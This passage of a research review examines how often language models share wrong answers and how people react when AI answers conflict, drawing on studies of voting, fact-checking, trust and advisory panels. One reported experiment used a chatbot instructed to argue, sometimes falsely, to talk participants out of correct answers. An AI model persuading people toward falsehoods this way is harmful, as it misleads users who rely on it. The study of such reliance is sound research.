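Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Having more options reduces shared wrong answers, but by much less than it would if the models chose at random.

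More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. According to the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies do so about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, this rises to about 74%. At that rate, if B were still wrong on 60% of A's errors, disagreement would miss 44% of A's errors instead of 36%.

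A user can still be better off with better models. If A's error rate fell from 20% to 10% at the same time, the number of missed errors per 100 questions would drop from about 7 to about 4, though comparing the two models would miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

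Models may make some of the same errors because they have similar guessing habits, rather than because they share a false belief. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models matched more often than expected by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Such pairs may also make matching guesses on real multiple-choice questions when they don't know the answer.

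Models can also share errors on open-ended questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a competition mathematics problem wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time, although they could have given almost any number.

Yes/no questions are the worst case, because two wrong answers always match. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues included 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. On these, five models averaged between 10% and 28% correct, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If two models were each right 20% of the time, disagreement between them would miss 80% of either model's errors, even if the models erred independently.

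### Voting and flagging are different tests

Correlated errors can stop a vote among models from finding the right answer, and they can also stop disagreement from revealing a wrong one. Evidence of the first failure is not necessarily evidence of the second. If nine models give a wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the vote fails, but a user who sees all ten answers still gets a warning.

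Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mainly tested voting. For four sets of yes/no or true/false questions, they collected 25 responses per question from each of five openly available models, for a total of 125 votes per question. They tried five ways of combining the votes, including a simple majority and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence. None consistently beat a single response, and all performed at about chance on questions about events after the models' training.

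The test sets had only 35 to 100 questions, so a moderate benefit from voting could have gone unnoticed. On the true/false reading questions, for example, one model's individual responses scored 74% on average and its majority vote scored 80%, but the margin of error on the second figure was about 8 points.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also suggest using models' predictions of what other models will answer to flag risky questions, which a system could then look up or pass to a person. They don't test this idea, and most of their results give little information about how many errors visible disagreement between models would catch.

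A benchmark of Colombian law lets us check both claims on the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without web access 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated that average, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models.

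In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models averaged about 75%, and the majority vote beat 11 of them. A non-expert who picked one of these models at random would usually have done better to follow the majority. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help", which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

As for flagging, the 87% figure describes only the models that failed, and on most questions some models did not fail. The 305 questions divide as follows:

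| Result across the 15 models | Questions |
|---|---|
| All right | 95 |
| Some right, some wrong | 205 |
| All wrong | 5 |

Suppose a user asks Gemini 3.1 Pro first and treats any different answer from the other 14 models as a warning. Gemini got 29 questions wrong. On at least 24 of those, another model gave the right answer, so the user would be warned. On the rest, every model was wrong, and the user would be warned only if the models didn't all choose the same wrong option. Disagreement would catch at least 83% of Gemini's errors.

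Disagreement also raises many false alarms. On 205 questions, some of the 15 models were right and others wrong, but Gemini was wrong on only 24 of these, or about one in nine, and right on the other 181. A user who looked up the answer whenever the models disagreed would catch nearly all of Gemini's errors, but she would have to look up two thirds of the questions.

Ignoring a small minority of dissenting models would reduce false alarms, but it would also suppress useful warnings. On 22 questions, only one, two or three of the 15 models were right, so ignoring the dissenters would have meant ignoring every right answer.

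Three of the five questions that every model got wrong may not reflect a shared misconception. Manrique and colleagues judged that one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested legal doctrine and one required a document that the models hadn't received. So on this benchmark, when one of the 15 models was wrong, at least one other almost always disagreed with it, and the larger problem was that the models disagreed so often.

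A user who checks answers against one other model would get fewer false alarms but miss more errors than a user who checks against 14. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models gave similar answers to each other, even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity is harmless, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. A second leading model would therefore disagree with the first less often than a weak model would, but that alone doesn't show whether it would catch more errors.

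### How often leading models disagree

Disagreement is also less useful as a warning if it happens too rarely or too often. Yang and Wang (2026) compared leading models of similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study published by the fact-checking company Lenz, they found that the models gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions. By the bound from the previous section, the less accurate model in a pair must be wrong on at least 8% of the questions if the two disagree on 16%, and on at least 19% if they disagree on 38%.

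*Beyond Benchmarks* tested five leading models from mid-2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on claims that people had submitted to Lenz's platform. The models could search the web and rated each claim on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". On 63% of 997 claims, at least one model gave a different verdict from the others.

Many of those differences are too small to count as disagreement in the sense used here. On 40% of claims, the widest gap between verdicts was one step, such as between "True" and "Mostly True", which may reflect different standards rather than different facts. On 23%, the gap was two or more steps, and on 3% one model chose "True" while another chose "False". The 23% is probably the better estimate of real conflict, although two models can differ by two steps because they understand "Mixed" differently.

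The disagreement rate depends on how many models the user consults. Pairs of the five models gave the same verdict on 49% to 76% of claims, depending on the pair, but all five did so on 37%. The rate also depends on the subject. Verdicts were at least two steps apart on 30% of health claims and 13% of history claims.

*Beyond Benchmarks* had no correct verdicts to check the models against, so it can't show how many of these disagreements caught an error in the answer a user would have seen first. But if each claim had exactly one right verdict on the scale, the models' average error rate would be at least 22%. This minimum counts the fewest verdicts that could be wrong on each claim, which is one if a single model dissented, two if two did, and at least three if there was no majority. The minimum is lower if "True" and "Mostly True" can both be acceptable verdicts on the same claim.

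The models' stated confidence gave little indication of these conflicts. They rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their verdicts. They agreed more often on claims where all five were confident, but a user would have to consult all five to know which claims those were.

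## What do people do when AI answers contradict each other?

Disagreement between AI answers can protect users only if they react to it. People who consult a single assistant tend to believe it, even when it has been wrong several times in a row, so they may dismiss an answer that contradicts it.

### How much people trust a single assistant

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a chatbot that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. On the fifth, it always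 argued against the participant's own answer, so the share of people it persuaded is a switch fraction.

Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others didn't. Here is how often people switched on the fifth question:

| Fifth question | Told the right answers? | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
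| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the chatbot's influence. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In the last two rows, the chatbot was talking people out of correct answers they had said they were 95% confident in, on average. The high figures in the first two rows are less surprising, because unsure people change their minds easily. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of these unsure people would have switched by chance.

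A general warning didn't prevent this. Participants in the first experiment were told that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically, and later experiments followed the same procedure.

Participants resisted some of the false claims. In the third experiment, among people who received no feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it on the first four questions when it argued for the right answer, but only 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Participants felt sure of themselves on most of these questions. But after resisting the chatbot on one question, they were no warier of it on the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

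These experiments probably overstate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot is when it makes a mistake, because the researchers instructed theirs to persuade and allowed it to make false statements. Having a conversation also made participants more likely to switch. In the third experiment, 42% of those who had a conversation switched on the fifth question, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer.

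Feedback reduced trust in the unreliable chatbot, but non-experts rarely get such feedback. If they could look up the right answer after each conversation, they would hardly need the chatbot. A contradictory answer from a second AI is weaker evidence but much easier to get. Jones and colleagues used one advisor at a time, so they didn't test whether a contradiction can partly substitute for feedback.

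### Two or three passages about one question

Lee and colleagues tested this more directly, by showing people passages that gave different answers to the same question. They first looked at how ChatGPT's answers vary in practice. They took 20 questions from TruthfulQA and collected 60 pairs of answers, by asking a question twice, rephrasing it, or asking ChatGPT whether its answer was correct. This produced the five types of difference mentioned earlier:

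- **Main answer:** the conclusions differ. One passage names China as the country that spends most on international tourism, and the other names the United States.
- **Detail volume:** the conclusions match, but one passage gives more supporting details.
- **Detail content:** the conclusions match and the passages give equally many details, but different ones. One passage about coffee in America describes a morning ritual, and the other describes the American Revolution.
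- **Detail expansion:** the details match, but one passage says more about them. Both say that gluten-free products lack nutrients, and one adds that they may contain extra sugar and fat.
- **Paraphrase:** only the wording differs.

Paraphrase was the most common type. The experiment used two of the types. Some participants read passages that contradicted each other, and others read passages that made the same claims in different words.

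Lee and colleagues asked 252 participants which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. Participants weren't allowed to search for the answer. They gave an answer and rated their confidence, then read one, two or three passages that they believed came from an AI assistant called Infomigo. Each passage argued for either the United Kingdom or Germany. The study used every possible combination and order of right and wrong passages, which made 14 groups of 18 people. Finally, participants answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's capacity from 1 to 7.

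People who read contradictory passages thought less of the AI. The estimated effect was small, about 0.16 standard deviations, and appeared whether people read two passages or three. One participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others were more forgiving because the reasoning in each passage seemed sound.

Lee and colleagues also report that contradictions improved comprehension, though the improvement was statistically significant only for people who read two passages, not three. Comprehension improved on the main answer and on a detail that differed between the passages, but not on a detail that was the same in all of them. Several participants said the conflict made them stop and think about the text. With three passages, some seem to have chosen the answer that most passages gave instead. One was confident in Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages".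 Lee and colleagues suggest that reading a third passage may also have tired people enough to make them skim.

The comprehension result is less secure than the result about the AI's capacity. Comprehension scores rose with the share of passages that were correct, which suggests that people lost marks for accurately repeating a wrong passage. If so, the scores partly measure whether people reached the right answer, not just how well they understood what they read.

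Average scores were also similar whether or not the passages conflicted. This comparison is fair because half of the passages were correct in both groups. The improvement appears only in a statistical model that adjusts for several other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. But when two passages contradict each other, one is always correct and the other wrong, so the model can't cleanly separate the benefit of seeing a contradiction from the benefit of reading a correct passage.

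Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model is not very accurate, and one when it is right more than 90% of the time. Their recommendation is based on a simulation that resampled their data to imitate models of different accuracy. Showing two answers improved comprehension at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, and showing three reduced it. Since the simulation reuses the same responses to the same question, it doesn't show that two is the right number for other questions.

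### More independent, but not more discerning

The most useful result for a non-expert is in a table of how often people abandoned their first answer. It covers participants whose first answer differed from the AI's, or from the majority of the passages if they conflicted. Of the 57 such participants who read a single passage or several consistent ones, 54 switched to the AI's answer. Of the 54 who read three contradictory passages, 38 did. (Two contradictory passages have no majority, so Lee and colleagues calculated no switch fraction for them.)

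A fall from 95% to 70% is too large to put down to chance. It looks like good news about over-reliance until the cases in which the AI was right are separated from those in which it was wrong:

| Passages | AI's answer, or the majority's | Participants who switched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Right | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Consistent | Wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, contradictory | Right | 27 of 38 (71%) |
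| Three, contradictory | Wrong | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Contradictory AI answers made people switch less often to wrong answers and, by about the same amount, to right ones, so over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose. People became more independent of the AI, but the data don't show that they got better at telling when it was wrong.

The data don't rule it out either. The last group had only 16 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 86%. The study could have missed a sizable difference in either direction.

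If people switch to the majority of the AI's answers less often, whether this helps them depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose 100 people disagree with the majority, and the majority is right in 80 of those cases. If the share who switch falls from 95% to 70% both when the majority is right and when it is wrong, 20 people miss a right answer and 5 avoid a wrong one. If the majority is right in only 60 cases, 15 miss a right answer and 10 avoid a wrong one. The second case may be closer to what happens when answers conflict, because a majority is usually less reliable when another answer differs than when all the answers agree. But the gains and losses balance only if the majority is right half the time and everyone who avoids its error was right to begin with.

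"Independent" may also overstate what some participants did. Someone who first answered the United Kingdom and then read two passages for Germany and one for the United Kingdom could keep her answer by siding with the one passage that agreed with it. One participant who read two conflicting passages saw that one matched his or her own answer and took this as a sign that it could be correct. People like this treat a contradiction as permission to keep believing what they already believed.

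Other participants chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent. These were poor guides to the truth here, because Lee and colleagues had edited the right and wrong passages to have the same structure and similar details. People also did worse on the main question if the first passage they read was wrong. This is a problem for a user who consults a second chatbot only after reading the first one's answer.

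These findings come from one question with two candidate answers, and the researchers adapted the passages from GPT-3.5 in 2023. Participants believed that every passage came from the same assistant. A user who sees one assistant contradict itself can reasonably conclude that it is unreliable. If two assistants from different companies disagree, she might instead decide that one is good and the other bad, and she may have a favorite. The next section covers panels of separate advisers and how the size of the split affects people.

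### Contradictions within a single answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that measured correlated errors, studied contradictions in two ways in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. First, they watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions each. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they ended up agreeing in 9 of 13 cases and were slightly more confident in those nine answers than in the 33 right ones.

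Participants in this study encountered two kinds of contradiction. Sometimes a single response contradicted itself, as when ChatGPT claimed that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo but also stated that each had hosted twice. At other times ChatGPT changed its answer when someone asked again or challenged it. People who noticed either kind often asked more questions. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded, and saw ChatGPT change the year of the car from 2008 to 2006. After three more rounds of checking individual facts, the participant reached the right answer.

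Prompting ChatGPT for more answers rarely helped. Kim and colleagues asked participants to repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as telling ChatGPT that it was wrong and should try again. Participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

The second study was an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight yes/no or either/or questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it gave links to sources. "Inconsistency" here meant two statements within one explanation that could not both be true, which is narrower than its meaning in the first study. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT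 had written for wrong answers, and didn't add any themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half.

This is how often participants agreed with Theta when it was wrong:

| Theta's wrong answer came with | Participants who agreed |
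|---|---|
| A consistent explanation | 83% |
| No explanation | 73% |
| A self-contradictory explanation | 70% |

So a contradictory explanation was no more persuasive than no explanation. But participants still accepted the answer 70% of the time when the explanation below contradicted it. Kim and colleagues had expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions because the explanations were short. In a final questionnaire, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because its responses were contradictory.

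These contradictions were also more helpful than a disagreement between two chatbots would usually be, because they revealed the right answer. In one explanation, a reader could divide 213 by 430 to find it. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. If one chatbot answers "skin" and another "lungs", the user sees the conflict but not the figures that resolve it.

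The experiment can't show whether contradictions make people more discerning, because none of the explanations for right answers contained one. If they had, participants might have rejected those answers just as often, as they seem to have done with the Nobel Prize question. The contradictions also occurred on only three questions, which the researchers had not chosen at random, so part of the difference could come from the questions themselves.

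Participants came closer to showing discernment when Theta's answers included links to sources. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. In written comments, 45 participants said they departed from Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. One of them wrote of trusting the information in the links more than Theta.

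This is also a contradiction, but between sources that participants did not trust equally. Participants had a reason to prefer one side, and in this experiment it was a good reason, because the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Two chatbots that sound equally confident give people no such reason. Even here, most participants who had links (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Some of that gap may be due to other differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

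### Ten answers at once

If people need to see a model's variability to stop trusting it too much, ten answers might work better than two. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) compared one answer with ten in a study of 19 people at a university, nearly all of them graduate students and many in computer science. Each participant considered one question under three conditions: a single GPT-4 response, ten responses, and ten responses with matching sentences in the same color. After each condition, they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust in the system and how human it seemed.

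Showing ten responses made no statistically significant difference to any of these. The interviews suggest this was partly because people drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of variation. One participant who saw many different answers to a logic puzzle decided the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked about the invention of the lightbulb, took the variety as evidence that the model was "really knowledgeable", because it kept producing more facts, whether or not they were all true. A third found the differing responses very lifelike. One person who had asked for advice said that a human would also answer differently if asked ten times.

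Repetition could be just as misleading. One participant got the same answer ten times about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and trusted it because they thought the model might be drawing on a reliable source. Another would not have checked Google. The answer was right, but repetition alone couldn't show that it was.

A user who picks the most common answer can be wrong, as the logic puzzle shows. It describes three women, two of whom have brothers, and asks which of them has an elder brother. The right answer is Clarissa, and it can't be Keira because she is the oldest in her family. In the set of ten responses that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight name Keira first and only two name Clarissa first.

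### Why the results differ

Contradictions lowered people's opinion of the AI in the experiment by Lee and colleagues but made no measurable difference to trust in the one by Swoopes and colleagues. The simplest explanation for the different results is that the first study had 252 participants and the second had 19. A study of 19 people would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one Lee and colleagues estimated, even though each person served as their own comparison.

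Participants in the two studies also saw different kinds of responses. In the Nobel Prize experiment, everyone in the conflicting groups read passages that could not all be right. Swoopes and colleagues assigned four questions, and only five people got the logic puzzle, where the responses plainly contradicted each other. The responses about Jupiter agreed on the main answer and differed in structure and emphasis. The advice about work-life balance was mostly to set boundaries. By the definition used here, many of the participants saw variation but little or no disagreement, so they had no particular reason to trust the responses less.

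People also have to notice a contradiction before they can react to it. Lee and colleagues made this fairly easy by putting the main answer at the start of each passage. In the experiment with Theta, a claim conflicted with figures further down, and readers sometimes had to do a calculation to find the conflict. That may partly explain why so many people accepted the contradictory explanations. But the results of the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Kim and colleagues didn't ask for a first answer, so their 70% includes people who would have given the wrong answer anyway. There were probably many of them, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

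People's opinion of an AI is a poor guide to whether they follow it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had learned that the chatbot was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on the fifth question. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, participants judged that the chatbot that had been wrong four times made more false statements than the one that had been right four times, but they followed both equally often. So someone who rates an AI lower after reading contradictory passages may still act on its next answer. Contradictions could also change people's behavior without changing their answers to a trust questionnaire, and Swoopes and colleagues didn't measure how often people adopted the model's answer.

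It is also unclear how long any effect lasts. In the Nobel Prize experiment, people saw a contradiction on only one question before the experiment ended. A user who sees two chatbots contradict each other on Monday might be more careful on Tuesday, when she asks only one of them. The experiments with the consistently wrong chatbot give some reason to doubt this, since people who had just rejected its false claims went on to trust it on the next question. But those people had only their own judgment to rely on when they rejected the claims. None of these studies tested whether a contradiction from a second AI would leave a more lasting impression.

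## How does the size of the split among AI advisers change reliance?

In the Nobel Prize experiment, people believed that all the conflicting passages came from one assistant. With a panel, the user sees several AI advisers as separate sources and can count how many are on each side. Tsuchiya and Baba compared panels that agreed with panels that split in *More Isn't Always Better*. When even one adviser dissented, people were usually less likely to switch from their own answer to the majority's, whether the majority was right or wrong.

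### The experiment

Each participant made 50 predictions in one of three tasks. Some predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, based on seven details such as age and occupation. Others predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and the rest predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. The participants were online workers who did the tasks in Japanese, and their first answers were right 64% of the time.

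The advisers were decision trees, simple models that make predictions by following a chain of yes/no questions about the profile. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on random samples of the same 500 cases and kept those that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test questions (70%). They worked out which three details had influenced each prediction most, and the language model GPT-4o, which didn't make the predictions, turned those details into a short, fluent explanation for participants to read.

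In the main experiment, 260 people had one, three or five advisers, with 26 to 32 people for each combination of task and panel size. After reading each prediction, they had to identify the details the adviser had relied on. Another 88 people, bringing the total to 348, had three advisers with human names and faces.

### One, three or five advisers

On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the median score was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, so Tsuchiya and Baba overstate their result when they write that panels of three "consistently" improved accuracy.

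Five advisers brought no statistically significant gain over one on any task, though the gain on the dating task fell just short. This doesn't show that five are worse than three, because a difference of a few percentage points can easily go undetected with groups of about 30 people.

Someone who simply copied the same adviser on every question would have scored 70%, which makes these scores less impressive. People with one adviser scored about the same on the income task, and even people with three typically scored lower on the dating task.

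Having more advisers didn't significantly change how often people switched, and it mattered much less than how the panel divided. On the income task, the switch fraction, measured against the majority's answer, was 54% with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five.

### How often people followed each kind of majority

A majority's margin is the number of advisers that support its answer minus the number that oppose it. If each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, each adviser that supports an answer multiplies its odds of being right by 7/3, and each one that opposes it divides those odds by 7/3. Advisers on opposite sides cancel out, so the odds depend only on the margin. Starting from even odds, a majority is right 70% of the time with a margin of 1, 93% with a margin of 3, and 99% with a margin of 5.

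Here is how often people switched to each kind of majority:

| Advisers for and against | Margin | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People switched more often when the margin was larger, but they also seem to have reacted to the dissent itself. On every task, they followed a 4–1 majority less often than a 3–0 majority, and a 3–2 majority less often than a 2–1 majority, although the margin in each pair was the same. These comparisons are between different groups of people answering different questions, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

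In panels of three, the switch fraction was significantly lower when the panel was split than when it was unanimous on all three tasks. In panels of five, a single dissenter lowered it significantly on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the fall from 88% to 74% on the income task was not significant. These results mostly support Tsuchiya and Baba's conclusion that one dissenter is enough to weaken conformity, though not for every task and panel size.

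The advisers were trees that had learned from the same 500 cases, and their errors were correlated, as language models' errors are. People who relied on a unanimous panel therefore had less reason to do so than the 93% suggests. The reported averages imply that panels of three were unanimous on roughly two thirds of the income questions, whereas three independent advisers who were each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only 37%.

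Each question had only two possible answers, so a participant who disagreed with the majority of advisers always had an ally in any adviser who dissented. Solomon Asch studied the effect of having an ally in the 1950s, in experiments where actors gave an obviously wrong answer about which of three lines matched another. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the group about 32% of the time when it was unanimous, but only about 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer.

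Asch's participants could see which line was right, so an ally made it easier for them to report what they saw. In the AI experiment, people were unsure of the answer and the dissenter could be wrong, so an ally may encourage someone to keep a bad answer as well as a good one.

### Fewer wrong switches and fewer right ones

Here are the results for panels of three, with right and wrong majorities counted separately, among people whose first answer differed from the majority's:

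| Task and panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 79% | 57% |
| Income, split 2–1 | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 58% | 53% |
| Reoffending, split 2–1 | 31% | 25% | 47% |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 68% | 57% |
| Dating, split 2–1 | 37% | 35% | 48% |

On the income task, people kept a right answer only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel that was wrong, but 60% of the time against a split one. Over-reliance therefore fell by 39 percentage points, but under-reliance rose by 44, because people switched from a wrong answer to a right one less often. On the other two tasks, switches to a wrong answer fell by 33 points and switches to a right answer by 22 or 23, which may be a sign of some discernment. The evidence for this is weak, because each person saw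 only a few cases of each kind and Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test whether the two drops differed.

The last column combines the gains and losses. When a participant and the majority disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right, so a coin toss between them would pick the right answer 50% of the time. People did slightly better than that after disagreeing with a unanimous panel, and about the same after disagreeing with a split one. Tsuchiya and Baba report no significant difference between the two in their text, but their table marks the difference on the income task (57% against 51%) as significant. Either way, split panels did not leave people with more right answers than unanimous ones.

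Another of their results seems to contradict this. On the income task, people's final answers were significantly more accurate than their first ones when the panel split, but not when it was unanimous. One reason is that people's first answers differed from the majority's much more often when the panel split, so the advice had many more chances to correct them. After a 2–1 split, 27% of final answers still differed from the majority's. People had switched in 44% of the cases where they first differed and kept their answer in 56%, so they must have first differed on roughly 0.27 / 0.56 = 48% of the questions. The same calculation gives about 19% for unanimous panels.

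The averages also imply that when a participant disagreed with a unanimous panel about income, the panel was right only about half the time. Participants still switched to the panel's answer in 84% of those cases, losing nearly as many right answers as they gained. This is the clearest sign of over-reliance in the experiment.

The improvement in accuracy after a split must have come from people who switched answers, because an answer that someone keeps is exactly as accurate after the advice as before it. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the improvement to people relying more on their own judgment, but that can explain why people avoided some losses, not why their accuracy rose.

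### Near-even splits

With five advisers, final answers were still significantly better than first answers on every task after a 4–1 split, but not on any task after a 3–2 split.

Looking only at cases where people first disagreed with the majority, we can see what they lost by holding out. This is how often their final answer was right:

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
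| 5–0 | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| 4–1 | 75% | 37% | 49% |
| 3–2 | 56% | 45% | 38% |

Participants made the right choice in 37% of cases after a 4–1 split on the reoffending task and in 38% after a 3–2 split on the dating task. In those cases, they kept too many wrong answers. Dissent appeared more helpful on the income task, especially after a 4–1 split, but the differences on that task were not significant.

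On all three tasks, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one significantly less often when a panel of five split 3–2 than when it was unanimous. They also kept more of their own right answers, but this increase was significant only on the income task (from 20% to 68%).

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion and information overload. One participant wrote that disagreement among three AIs was confusing. But people with five advisers did not rate the AI support as significantly more confusing than people with one did, and the average ratings were all below 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Because participants answered the questionnaire at the end, it could have missed confusion about particular questions.

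A near-even split may give people little information. If advisers' errors are independent, a 3–2 or 2–1 majority is no more reliable than a single adviser. The 2–1 majority did help people, but they followed it more often than the 3–2 majority. There may also have been too few 3–2 splits to detect a small gain.

### Confidence

On the income task with three advisers, confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 out of 6 after unanimous advice and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after a split. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

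In panels of five, the change in confidence depended on the size of the split. After a 3–2 split, confidence fell significantly on the income task (from 3.79 to 3.17) and the reoffending task (from 3.54 to 3.13), but not on the dating task. After a 4–1 split, it rose slightly on all three tasks, although none of these changes was significant. Tsuchiya and Baba write that confidence "consistently declined" when advisers diverged, but in their own data it didn't decline after 4–1 splits.

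The experiment suggests that one dissenter among five is a weak warning, since people were about as confident after the advice as before it. It didn't measure whether people who became less confident would have checked the answer.

### Were the unanimous questions easier?

Tsuchiya and Baba drew a set of decision trees for each participant and recorded where the trees disagreed, so they didn't control which questions split the panel. Models tend to agree on clear-cut cases, so participants may have treated unanimous and split panels differently partly because the questions themselves differed.

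The questions probably did differ. On the income task, before seeing any advice, people with three advisers gave an average confidence of 3.90 on questions where the panel would be unanimous and 3.47 where it would split. The dating task showed a similar gap, but the reoffending task did not. On the income task, people's first answers also differed from the panel's majority on about half of the split questions, which is what random guessing would produce, compared with about a fifth of the unanimous ones.

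It is hard to tell whether this makes the effect of dissent look larger or smaller than it is. People who are unsure are usually easier to persuade, so they should have switched more often on the harder questions, which would make the true effect larger than it appears in the figures. But someone who disagrees with a unanimous panel about a clear-cut case has probably overlooked something, which the advisers could point out in their explanations. That would raise the switch fraction for unanimous panels and make the effect of dissent look larger than it is.

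The panels also gave people different arguments to read. A participant who disagreed with a unanimous panel read three explanations for the opposite answer and none for her own, while with a split panel she read two against her answer and one for it. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading an argument on her side rather than from how many advisers disagreed with her. To separate these influences, researchers would have to assign the split at random and keep the arguments the same.

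### Social pressure or evidence?

People might follow a unanimous panel because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with it (normative influence) or because they take the agreement as evidence (informational influence). Tsuchiya and Baba found signs of both in participants' comments. One participant felt obliged to go along with a majority, while another thought the majority "seemed more correct".

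People's ratings suggest that most felt little pressure from the AI. When asked whether it was pushy or put pressure on them, they gave average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, and these were not significantly higher with five advisers than with one. In one group, which had five advisers on the reoffending task, people who felt more pressure switched more often.

In two groups, people who considered the AI more intelligent than themselves also switched more often. According to the text, these were the groups with three advisers on the income and reoffending tasks, but in the table of correlations the income result belongs to the group with five. Tsuchiya and Baba tested 18 correlations of these two kinds, and about one would be significant by chance, so the three significant ones they found are only suggestive.

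Making the advisers seem more human made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy on any task. If people relied on the advisers mainly because of social pressure, this change might have increased their reliance. On the income task, people switched 63% of the time when three advisers had faces, names and a conversational tone, and 64% when they didn't. In the human-like version of that task, people who felt more pressure did switch more often, and one complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy".

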